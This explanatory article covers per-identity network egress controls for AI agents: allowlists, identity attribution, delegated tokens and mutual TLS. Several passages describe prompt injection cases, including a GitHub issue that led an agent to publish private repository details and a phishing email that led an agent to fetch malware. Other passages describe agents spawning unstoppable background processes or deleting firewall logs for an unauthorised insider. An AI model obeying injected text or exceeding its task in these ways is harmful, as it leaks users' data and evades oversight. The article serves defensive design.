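# Per-identity egress policy for autonomous agents

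## What is a per-agent egress policy, and what is it meant to prevent?

A per-agent egress policy sets which outside systems each AI agent in an organisation may contact. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often with no person watching. It might read a ticket, query a database, run a script and send a message, using the result of each step to choose the next. Egress is network traffic leaving the environment where the agent runs. The policy lists allowed destinations for each agent's identity, so a bookkeeping agent may reach the accounting service but a programming agent may not, even if both run on the same machines.

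Official definitions describe agents as systems that need little or no human involvement. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes agents that act without requiring human intervention. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks of this autonomy.

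The enforcement point is the proxy, gateway or part of the operating system's kernel that applies the rules by allowing or denying each outbound request. An allowlist is the set of destinations one identity may reach. Under default deny, the enforcement point refuses every request that no rule permits. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026) describes a strict version of this in the company's OpenShell sandbox, which blocks every outbound connection unless a declared rule names both the destination and the program file making the connection.

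*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) uses the end-to-end argument from network design to explain why an egress policy should be enforced outside the agent, rather than by instructing the agent where it may go. Under that argument, a function belongs at the endpoints of a network when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. For egress control the endpoint is the agent, and an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks.

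Each egress decision depends on two checks, authentication and authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting that party access. Either check can fail while the other works. If an agent's allowlist is too broad, data can still leak despite sound authentication, although the organisation can attribute the leak to the right agent. Weak authentication undermines even a tight allowlist, because any program can impersonate the agent with the broadest access and use its permissions. A request with no verified identity matches no allowlist, so a default-deny policy refuses it.

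### Three ways an agent's traffic goes wrong

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) attributes it to the fact that language models receive the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. An attacker can therefore inject instructions without access to the agent, by placing them in something it will read. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives log lines, incident tickets and tool descriptions as examples. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a phishing email whose text leads a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. That download begins with an outbound request, so egress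 rules affect what comes in as well as what goes out.

An agent may also run compromised software. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an attacker who publishes a malicious package or plugin, such as a calculator that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. Narasimha adds that a tool server's operator, or an intruder, can change its responses at any time, so checking the server at installation is not enough. The language model may behave correctly throughout, because the outbound connection comes from the code underneath it, where instructions to the model have no effect.

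Agents also exceed their tasks without an attacker. Tran and colleagues point to agents that disclose information in the wrong context or go beyond what the user asked for, and Narasimha lists model error, hallucination and feedback loops under "benign failure". *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) cites a two-week red-teaming study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents turned short conversational requests into background processes with no stopping condition.

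An egress policy can work without determining which of these has happened. Narasimha's design centres on the assumption that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later tool call, so a control counts only if it still holds then. Filters that look for malicious text give a weaker assurance. Willison notes that vendors like to claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep rewording until something gets through. An allowlist permits the same destinations however persuasive the text is. But it is a coarse control. Tran and colleagues concede that controlling connections alone can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from oversharing with an approved one.

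Each threat is worse when an agent runs unattended. A person watching might notice that a request to summarise a page has produced an outgoing email, but with nobody there, the injected instruction runs to completion. It may also outlast the session, because some agents carry memory from one session to the next. Malicious code in a package can run longer before anyone checks the machine. An agent can also keep repeating its own mistake, as in the repair loop Narasimha describes, which restarts the same service over and over.

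An allowlist lets a person approve a destination once, in advance, for one agent. This is a middle course between requiring approval for every request and asking for approval less often. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the six agencies list network egress among the actions that should need human approval, alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records. But if every request needed approval, an agent could not run unattended, since even a call to its own model is egress when the model runs elsewhere. Practice is moving toward fewer approvals. Willison recorded in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, in which its coding agent Claude Code stops less often for permission, the default on three of its subscription plans.

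### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. An attacker has nothing worth stealing if the agent has no private data, and cannot deliver the instruction if the agent reads no untrusted content. If the agent cannot communicate externally, an injection may still succeed, but the data does not leave.

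*My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) illustrates this with a demonstration by Invariant Labs against GitHub's official tool server. The server let an agent read public issues (which anyone can write), read private code repositories, and open pull requests. The researchers wrote a test issue asking for a fuller author biography and a list of everything else the user was working on. In response, the agent published descriptions of the user's private repositories in a public pull request. All three capabilities came from one tool talking to one service, so a rule that allowed traffic to that service would not have stopped the theft.

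Removing any one of the three ingredients is enough to prevent this kind of attack, and Willison thinks the outbound channel is usually the easiest to remove. That seems right for most business agents, which often have to handle private records and messages from strangers but rarely need to contact arbitrary addresses. He warns that overly broad allowlists still let data out. He also limits the idea to data theft. If an agent's tools can do damage without leaking anything, malicious instructions alone are enough to cause harm. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Narasimha describes it, covers that case by widening the third property, external communication, to include changing state. An egress policy only partly prevents such damage, because the harmful change may be made through an ordinary request to a permitted system.

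### An invented example

Suppose a company runs three agents. Each one needs to reach the model endpoint (the address of the service that runs its language model) and a few destinations of its own. The coding agent's destinations include pypi.org, the public index of Python packages, and files.pythonhosted.org, which serves the package files.

| Agent (invented) | Destinations it needs | Count | Extra destinations under one shared allowlist |
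|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | model endpoint, finance API, vendor API | 3 | 5 |
| Coding agent | model endpoint, github.com, pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org | 4 | 4 |
| Support agent | model endpoint, ticket system, mail service | 3 | 5 |

The three agents need 3, 4 and 3 destinations. All three need the model endpoint, so a single shared allowlist holds 8 distinct destinations. Every agent may use all of them, which permits 3 × 8 = 24 agent–destination pairs. Separate allowlists permit only 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 pairs and exclude the 14 that serve no task.

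Some of those 14 matter a good deal. The invoice agent holds financial records and reads documents from outsiders, and the shared list also lets it reach github.com and the mail service, from which data can travel almost anywhere. The support agent, which reads messages from strangers, can reach the finance API. It may have no credentials there, but the network no longer blocks the connection. Separate lists reduce the invoice agent's outside destinations from several to one. They don't eliminate the trifecta, because the agent still has private data, untrusted invoices and the vendor API as a way out.

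In general, let D₁ to Dₙ be the sets of destinations that n agents need, and let U be their union. A shared allowlist gives every agent access to all of U, so it permits n × |U| agent-destination pairs, where |U| is the number of destinations in U. Separate allowlists permit |D₁| + … + |Dₙ| pairs. The two totals are equal only when all the agents need exactly the same destinations, and the gap grows as their needs diverge. For example, if ten agents share a model endpoint and each needs three other destinations that no other agent needs, there are 31 destinations in all, so a shared list permits 310 pairs and separate lists permit 40. These counts measure opportunity but are a poor guide to harm, since one mail service may be more useful to an attacker than a dozen package mirrors.

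Maiti, who works in the industry and founded a security company, describes a similar division for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, with a separate allowlist for each type of agent. Research and development agents may reach a model provider, GitHub and a project tracker. Operations agents may reach the same model provider and two messaging services. Security audit agents may reach the model provider, every machine in the fleet and the cloud platform's metadata endpoint, an internal address where a machine can get information about itself and credentials. A single merged list would also let the agents that write code reach that endpoint. The paper calls the full arrangement a target architecture, and it is better evidence of how an operator might divide access than of how well that division works in practice.

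### The principles behind it

This reasoning applies beyond language models. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about people and programs sharing one computer, and three of their eight design principles apply here almost unchanged. Their glossary even defines the problem, under "confinement", as letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing them.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says the principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and also gives a rationale for where to install "firewalls". The 14 surplus pairs in the invented company measure how far it falls short of least privilege.

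The principle of fail-safe defaults, credited to E. Glaser (1965), is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to list a destination that an agent needs, the agent's work fails and somebody complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden destinations and forgets a dangerous one, the traffic passes and the mistake goes unnoticed in normal use.

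Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and it implies, they add, "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". The policy must therefore be per-agent, because an enforcement point that cannot distinguish the invoice agent from the coding agent can only apply the union of their lists. The principle also rules out unchecked routes, such as an unfiltered shell next to a filtered browser. Tran and colleagues draw the same lesson from Ethane, an earlier design for centrally controlled networks, whose central argument was that network policies work only if all traffic passes the enforcement point. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls for uniform controls across web browsing, APIs, messaging, email, shell commands and add-on programs, and reports that only some agents have even basic network filtering.

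Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles, including least privilege, as warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because someone has to know what the job requires. Booth and colleagues leave open how an operator could set minimal permissions for an agent if nobody can fully foresee, at deployment, what it will need to do. The coding agent's four destinations are enough until a project needs a package from another host, and then either the task fails or someone widens the list. Tran and colleagues would grant narrow, revocable permissions for each task, specifying the destination, type of data and purpose of the transfer. They leave the question of how fine-grained these permissions should be to future research.

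## Whose identity should an outbound request carry?

Separate allowlists help only if each request carries an identity that the enforcement point can match to one of them. That identity could be the person who started the agent, an account shared by many programs, the agent itself, or the agent and person together. The choice determines which rules apply and what an investigator can later learn from the log.

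Suppose Dana, a contractor at the invented company, asks the coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent contacts github.com.

| Identity on the request | What the policy can permit | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own login | Everything Dana may reach | dana |
| Shared service account | Everything any agent on the account needs | agents-shared |
| One identity per agent type | What the coding agent needs, whoever is asking | coding-agent |
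| One identity per run | What this run needs | coding-agent, run 4127 |
| Agent identity paired with the user's | What the coding agent needs and Dana may also reach | coding-agent, run 4127, for dana |

Dana's login is the quickest to set up. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST identity specialists, people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. The log then shows Dana contacting github.com even when the agent did it, which undermines non-repudiation (the ability to prove afterwards who did something). The permissions are also wider in practice than they look. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) observe in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a person opens one record at a time and chooses what to take elsewhere, while an agent with the same credential can collect every record it can reach.

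A shared service account keeps Dana's name out of the log but replaces it with nothing useful. It also brings back the 24 agent–destination pairs of the single merged allowlist. If someone steals the account's key, the company can't cancel it without stopping all three agents.

One identity per agent type reduces the permissions to 10 pairs, and it suits work that no particular person requested, such as a nightly invoice run. But if forty copies of the coding agent are running, the log doesn't show which one made a request, and everyone who can talk to the agent can use all of its access. An identity per run solves the first problem and lets an administrator stop run 4127 alone, or give it less access than the type normally gets. Nobody can write rules in advance for a run that doesn't exist yet, so each run still needs a recorded link to a type. Someone reading the log a month later also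 needs that link to know what run 4127 was.

Of the five options, only pairing the agent with the user lets a rule depend on both. The best arrangement is probably a per-run identity that resolves to a type, with the user's identity added when there is one. It takes the most work to run because the user's identity has to travel with the request to the enforcement point.

### What NIST and the six agencies ask for

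NIST has not settled whose identity a request should carry. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues pose questions and set no requirements. They ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also ask how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. One proposed area of work would link specific users to agents to keep someone accountable. The project would cover agents inside an enterprise and initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

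The comment period closed on 2 April 2026. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by a co-author of the paper. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The clearest sign of its staff's views is the blog post, where they lean towards giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. This is close to the last row of the table.

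The six agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, give more definite advice. They recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal (a party that can hold permissions) with its own keys or certificates. Operators should keep a trusted registry of agents, tie each identity to authorised roles, and deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. They should also periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, which fits an identity per running agent better than one per type. The agencies also advise replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and having a central decision point verify identity and authorisation for every request. This is considered advice, illustrated with scenarios rather than backed by measurements.

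### The intersection rule

A delegated request is one that an agent makes on behalf of a named person or another agent. It may go only to destinations that are on the agent's allowlist (A), open to the user (U) and within the organisation's ceiling (O), so the permitted set is A ∩ U ∩ O.

The coding agent's allowlist has four destinations. Suppose Dana, as a contractor, may reach only three, and the company's ceiling includes all eight destinations in use.

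| Destination | Coding agent | Dana | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| github.com | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| pypi.org | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| files.pythonhosted.org | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| Ticket system | no | yes | yes | refuse |

Two destinations remain, so the agent can edit code for Dana but can't install a new Python package. If the company thinks that is too strict, it should change Dana's entitlement, since widening the agent's allowlist would make no difference. Omar, a permanent employee, may reach all eight destinations, but when the agent acts for him it can reach only its own four, which don't include the finance API. If the company removes github.com from the ceiling during an incident, Dana's set shrinks to one destination and Omar's to three, without anyone editing a personal or agent list.

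One scenario from the six agencies shows what happens when the user's permissions are not checked. An organisation gives a patching agent broad write access. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Under the intersection rule, the deletion would fail because the insider lacks the rights to do it.

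If a company keeps no list of permitted destinations for each person, U is effectively every destination, so intersecting with it restricts nothing. Many limits on a person's access also apply within a destination. Dana and Omar may both reach github.com, but only Omar may read the payments code there. If the agent logs in to GitHub under its own broad account, Dana can read that code through the agent, and a rule about destinations won't prevent it. GitHub would have to apply the intersection again, which it can do only if the request identifies Dana.

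### The confused deputy

This problem is decades older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX and kept usage statistics in a file there, so the administrators gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

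Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which to use. Checking file names would not have helped, because users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the administrators added the licence.

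The intersection rule would have protected the billing file, since the user had no right to write to it. But applying the rule to every request would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, which the user had no right to touch either. Similarly, if Dana had no personal right to use the model endpoint, a strict intersection would block the agent's calls to its language model and stop it before it did anything. A policy therefore has to separate requests the agent makes for its own operation from requests it makes for a user.

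Tymshare's engineers tried a system call for "switching hats" that let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using. It worked for the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The more serious problem for agents is that Hardy's compiler could be trusted to declare the right authority, while an agent under an attacker's control would declare whichever one gave it more access. The enforcement point should therefore decide which authority applies, for example by letting requests to the model endpoint carry the agent's own identity and requiring a user's identity for everything else.

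Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to hand over. With an allowlist, the agent instead names a destination in text, and the enforcement point looks up whether the agent has permission. Hardy leaves showing that access lists do not solve the problem as an exercise for the reader.

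### Recording a chain of delegation

OAuth is a widely used standard for granting a program limited access to a service through a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) extends it to cases where one party acts for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If A impersonates B, the recipient of the token cannot tell A from B. If B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity and the token can name both.

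To get a token that identifies both Dana and the agent, a program sends the authorization server a token for each. The server then decides whether to issue the combined token. If the program sends only Dana's token, the result can only be impersonation. Dana's token can also include a "may_act" claim identifying the party entitled to act for her, which the server can check before issuing any token.

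The combined token identifies the user as its subject ("sub") and puts the agent in an "act" claim, short for actor. If the coding agent then passes part of Dana's task to a second agent that runs tests, the new token nests one "act" claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-runner",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, so the test runner is making this request. The coding agent, nested inside, acted before it. An investigator can read inwards to trace the chain back towards the first agent that acted for Dana.

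Access decisions may use much less of this. The standard requires whoever receives the token to consider only its top-level claims and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". An enforcement point that follows this rule can intersect Dana's permissions with the test runner's but not with the coding agent's. If the test runner had the broader allowlist, the coding agent could extend its reach by delegating. The authorization server has to prevent this by writing the reduced permissions into the new token. Jones suggests limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, and one of the standard's examples issues a token that lasts a minute. Short lifetimes matter because each exchange is a one-off event, so cancelling the coding agent's token does not automatically cancel the test runner's.

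The standard also doesn't specify how to prove that a chain is complete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain across several exchanges, and they propose six ways of doing so. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a closely related proposal from April, covers tool calls and calls between agents, and would define when the nested actors become authoritative. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, instead addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. All three are drafts that expire between 27 October and 17 December 2026, and a company building on any of them should expect changes.

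### Subagents and tool servers

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to carry out part of a task. In the simplest arrangement, it inherits everything its parent has, including the credential. Nobody needs to decide what the subagent may do, but its requests look exactly like the parent's in the log, and a mistake or injection in any subagent can affect everything the parent can access.

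The alternative is to narrow permissions at each step, so that a subagent's allowlist is a subset of its parent's. Suppose the coding agent is working for Omar and can reach all four destinations, and it starts two subagents. One installs packages and needs the model endpoint, pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. The other reviews code and needs the model endpoint and github.com. Inheritance allows 2 × 4 = 8 agent–destination pairs, while narrowing allows 3 + 2 = 5. With narrowing, the installer, which runs third-party code, cannot reach github.com.

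Someone has to choose the smaller allowlist for a subtask, and the parent agent may be the only party that knows what the subtask requires. The parent can safely propose the list if the enforcement point removes any access the parent doesn't have. A manipulated parent could still pass on its whole allowlist, but it could not create new access. The six agencies would go further and prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, or from starting unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. They would also revoke a subtask's elevated rights as soon as it finishes. NIST's specialists mention Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to pass authorisation along a chain and narrow it with each delegation.

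Even narrow subagents can produce a confused deputy. The installer can't reach github.com, but it reports to its parent, the coding agent, which can. If a malicious package gets instructions into that report, the parent may follow them and send the data itself. At the enforcement point, this looks like an ordinary request from the coding agent to a permitted destination.

A tool server, a program that carries out actions when agents call it, hides more. Suppose the company adds one that can reach the mail service, the ticket system and github.com, and lets the invoice agent call it. The invoice agent's allowlist grows from three destinations to four, but the agent can now reach seven, because the tool server can contact three more for it. If the server connects under its own name, those requests are permitted by the server's allowlist and logged under the server's name, so the invoice agent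 can send email without appearing in any log entry about email. The six agencies warn that tools may operate outside an agent system's monitoring boundary and that a compromised agent could use them to send data out quietly.

A company can deal with this by running a separate copy of the server for each agent, with its own allowlist, or by having the server pass on the caller's identity in a delegated token. If neither is possible, the company should count everything the server can reach as part of the agent's allowlist when deciding whether to let the agent call the server. For a tool server that another company runs, that may be the only choice, because the server's onward requests never cross the customer's enforcement point.

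### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

Millstone and colleagues avoid this loss of identity by checking each call before it reaches the tool. Their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, puts a proxy between the agent and the system it calls. The proxy identifies the calling agent and translates each call into a typed action on a resource, such as "list these issues". It can refuse the call, hold it for approval, narrow it, or remove fields from the response before it reaches the agent.

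Two tiers of policy govern each call. The owner policy, which the party responsible for the data writes, sets the maximum anyone can get, and a call with no matching owner permit fails. The agent policy applies to one registered agent and can only remove permissions. Where rules disagree about whether to permit, hold or deny a call, the strictest result wins, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. Writing T(x) for the set of exchanges that x allows, the guarantee is

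T(owner and agent policies) ⊆ T(owner policy),

and every call that actually runs must also lie within T(credential), the reach of the credential the proxy uses. If that credential is Dana's, the three limits match the intersection rule: ceiling, agent and user. If it belongs to a shared service account, the user term disappears. The design also differs from a default-deny allowlist for each agent in one way that matters, since an agent with no registered policy gets the whole of the owner's ceiling.

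The proofs assume that the deployment meets several conditions. The platform must attach the agent's identity where the agent can't alter it, and every request and response must pass through the proxy. The translation into typed actions must cover every field that the policy governs. If the proxy can't combine a caller's query with the policy's restrictions so that both hold, it must refuse the call. It may drop a field from a write only if leaving it out doesn't change the stored value, and it must send nothing for a call on hold until an authorised decision arrives. The proofs also assume that the owner has chosen the right ceiling, and they don't cover supply-chain attacks or a compromised proxy.

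Their evaluation used 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. They ran each task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and configuration, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison gave four models the same six written data-handling rules, with and without the proxy. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% without the proxy and 0.2% with it. When each scenario was weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The written rules alone did little to keep protected data from the agents, which received it in 55.1% of trials without the rules and 52.1% with them.

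The proxy also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, as judged by a language model, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that drop was intended, because policy was supposed to deny ten of the tasks and hold two. Only five tasks were supposed to pass through untouched, which the authors say is too few to estimate how often the proxy would block harmless work. A fault in the mock systems affected 116 trials in the main comparison, and excluding them changed that comparison's reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points. Across all the configurations with the full proxy, four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never seen but had worked out from a visible name and the company's usual format.

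These results are good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, with some reservations. The authors work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the design, and they tested tool calls to mock systems rather than network connections. One comparison, on a single model, added the proxy's controls one layer at a time, but no comparison separated the owner policy from the agent policy, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much each contributed. The claim that an agent policy never permits more than the owner policy allows rests on the proofs and on separate tests that the code follows the formal model.

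The benchmark also did not test chains of agents. The proxy can govern a subagent's call only if the platform identifies the subagent as the caller. A subagent that inherits its parent's identity would get its parent's policy too. The proxy does not secure messages between agents.

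## How can the network tell which agent sent a request?

When the coding agent contacts github.com, the proxy receives a network connection. The available evidence is the connection's source address, the program that opened it, and any certificate, token or header it carries. Attribution means using this evidence to determine which agent identity the request belongs to. Attribution methods differ mainly in who controls the evidence.

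### Why the agent cannot name itself

The simplest method is a header, a line of text at the start of a web request. Each of the coding agent's requests might include `X-Agent-ID: coding-agent`, and the proxy would apply the coding agent's allowlist. This works as long as every agent writes its own name, but an agent under an attacker's control or a malicious package running alongside it can write any name.

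Let S(a) be the set of identities for which agent a can produce evidence that the enforcement point accepts, and let Dⱼ be the allowlist of identity j. The agent can then reach

R(a) = ⋃ Dⱼ, taken over every j in S(a).

An agent that can present only its own identity can reach only the destinations on its own allowlist. If the network identifies agents by a request header, an agent can claim any identity in the company, so a compromised invoice agent can reach all 8 destinations instead of 3. The log is also unreliable, because it records whichever name the agent wrote. The network therefore has to identify an agent by something the agent cannot choose.

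SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming running programs, applies this rule when a program first obtains an identity. A program that has just started has no secret to prove its identity, so SPIFFE forbids the issuing software from requiring one. The issuer should instead identify the caller using information from the operating system's kernel or from the orchestrator, the system that starts and places containers. Its method must not "require the workload to actively participate".

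Agent-written headers can still be useful for other purposes, such as adding a task description to a log that marks it as the agent's claim. The other methods all narrow S(a), but by different amounts.

| Method | What it ties the request to | Who sets or issues it | Who could forge or borrow it | How finely it separates agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header the agent writes | Nothing beyond the text itself | The agent | Any agent | To any level, if agents are truthful |
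| Source address | Whatever is using that address | The network or orchestrator | Anything that shares the address or gets it next | One identity per address |
| Dedicated network path | The sandbox at the other end | The host platform | Any program in the sandbox | One per sandbox |
| Workload label | The pod carrying the label | Whoever deploys or edits the pod | Anyone who may change labels | One per distinct set of labels |
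| Client certificate | A name and a private key | A certificate authority | Anyone who can copy or use the key | One per certificate, down to a single run |
| Bearer token | A name and some permissions | An authorization server | Anyone who obtains the token | One per token, which can also name the user |
| Token with proof of possession | A name, some permissions and a private key | An authorization server | Anyone who can use both the token and the key | One per token, which can also name the user |
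| Program path and hash | The program file that opened the connection | The operator lists the path and the platform records the hash | Any agent able to run that program | One per program |

### Source addresses and dedicated paths

An agent normally doesn't choose its network address, so an address is better evidence than a header. But Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, can reassign addresses. It runs software in pods, each a group of one or more containers sharing an address. A pod gets a new address whenever Kubernetes recreates it, and a freeCodeCamp tutorial warns that a rule written for the old address may then apply to a different workload. If the support agent's new pod receives the invoice agent's old address, it also gains access to the finance API until someone corrects the rule. In a large system, correcting rules quickly could mean updating thousands of machines several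 times a second, according to the documentation for Cilium, a networking and security product for Kubernetes.

A source address is good evidence of which agent sent a request only if the platform guarantees which agent is using it. SPIFFE permits identification by source address only if the network supports strong authentication by address, for example because the connection never leaves the machine.

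A dedicated network path can provide this guarantee. On Linux, a platform can give each sandbox its own network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces and routes, with a single route that leads to the proxy. The proxy can then identify the sandbox by the path a request arrives on. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a stricter arrangement. When OpenShell runs an agent in a Docker or Podman container, it turns off the container's networking and leaves only a private Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine. A virtual machine gets no network device and communicates with its host through a similar channel. On Kubernetes, the separation depends on the cluster's network plugin enforcing the restrictions, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that it does.

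Nothing an agent writes in a request can change which socket the request came through. However, every program inside the sandbox uses the same socket and so has the same identity.

### Workload labels

A label is a key and a value attached to a pod, such as `agent=coding`. According to Cilium's *Terminology*, Cilium derives each pod's network identity from its security-relevant labels and updates the identity when those labels change. Pods with the same relevant labels share one identity, whichever machine they run on. A restarted pod therefore keeps its identity even though its address has changed.

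Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates this with two sandboxes labelled team-a and team-b. One policy allows team-a to reach github.com. Copying a repository from GitHub then works in team-a but times out in team-b until another policy allows team-b as well. An optional step sends commands from outside, with an `X-Sandbox-ID` header that selects the sandbox. The header only routes the command, and what the sandbox can reach still depends on its label.

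Each sandbox in the demonstration also has its own Kubernetes service account, the identity a pod uses when it calls Kubernetes itself. Cilium takes the network identity from the label, not from this account, and Agent Sandbox notes that deleting both accounts would leave the results unchanged. Guarding service accounts closely therefore does not protect the network policy if many people can edit labels.

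Other products do use the service account. Calico can select workloads by service account name, as Tigera's *Use service accounts rules in policy* explains. *Agengateway waypoint egress*, a guide from the software company Solo, describes a proxy that allows or refuses calls based on the caller's service account, though Solo doesn't yet support the feature for production use.

Policies that select pods by label depend on who controls the labels. *CVE-2023-39347*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in how Cilium chose policies when a pod was updated. Cilium relied on labels supplied by the user, which could include the label for the pod's Kubernetes namespace (a named division of the cluster, unrelated to a network namespace). If an attacker with permission to update pod labels supplied a namespace that didn't exist, none of the real namespace's policies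 applied to the pod. The flaw could also affect policies that refer to service accounts. Cilium has since fixed it, but an ordinary label such as `agent=coding` is still only as trustworthy as the people and programs allowed to edit it, which may include an agent that administers the cluster.

Labels can in principle distinguish individual runs. Cilium's *Limiting Identity-Relevant Labels* says that nearly all labels count towards identity by default, so a pod with a unique label gets its own identity. It recommends that larger operators exclude such labels from identity, because otherwise Cilium has to keep creating new identities. Labels therefore suit agent types better than individual runs.

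### Client certificates and mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to secure websites. Usually only the server proves its identity, using a certificate in which a certificate authority ties a name to a public key. Under mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

*Smokescreen*, the proxy that carries most of Stripe's outbound traffic, typically identifies each client by its certificate. It checks the certificate against a configured set of authorities and lists of revoked certificates. By default, it then takes the client's name from the certificate's "common name" field and looks up that client's allowlist.

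A SPIFFE name has two main parts, a trust domain and a path. The trust domain represents the organisation or environment whose authority vouches for the name, and the path identifies the program. The invented company might name one run of its coding agent `spiffe://example.com/agent/coding/run-4127`. Including the agent type in the path gives anyone reading the log the link from run to type. The name would get from the issuer to the proxy as follows:

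1. The orchestrator starts run 4127 in its own pod. The company's launching system has already registered which properties of the pod correspond to the name.
2. The agent's program connects to a local socket and asks for a certificate. In the interface that SPIFFE defines, this request has no parameters, so the program cannot ask for a particular name.
3. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, learns from the kernel which process is calling. Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, describes how SPIRE then looks up properties such as the process's pod, service account and container image, and compares them with the registrations.
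4. SPIRE signs a certificate containing the name, and the program receives it together with a private key. By default the certificate lasts an hour.
5. The program connects to the proxy. During the TLS handshake the proxy presents its own certificate. The program presents the one for run 4127 and signs part of the handshake with the private key. It then asks the proxy to open a connection to github.com.
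6. The proxy validates the certificate, extracts the SPIFFE name and looks up the rules for that name.

Google Cloud's *Use frontend mTLS with Secure Web Proxy* documents the last two steps for a proxy that Google offers for AI agents and other workloads. For validation, SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* adds several checks to the usual certificate checks. The proxy must reject a certificate with more than one SPIFFE-type name, because two names would complicate authorisation and auditing. It must also reject a certificate that can be used to sign other certificates.

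The proxy also has to match the authority to the trust domain. If it trusted both the company's authority and a partner's, and accepted any name signed by either, the partner could issue a certificate for run 4127. Envoy's *SPIFFE Certificate Validator (proto)* describes how this widely used proxy prevents that by choosing which authority to trust based on the domain in the name.

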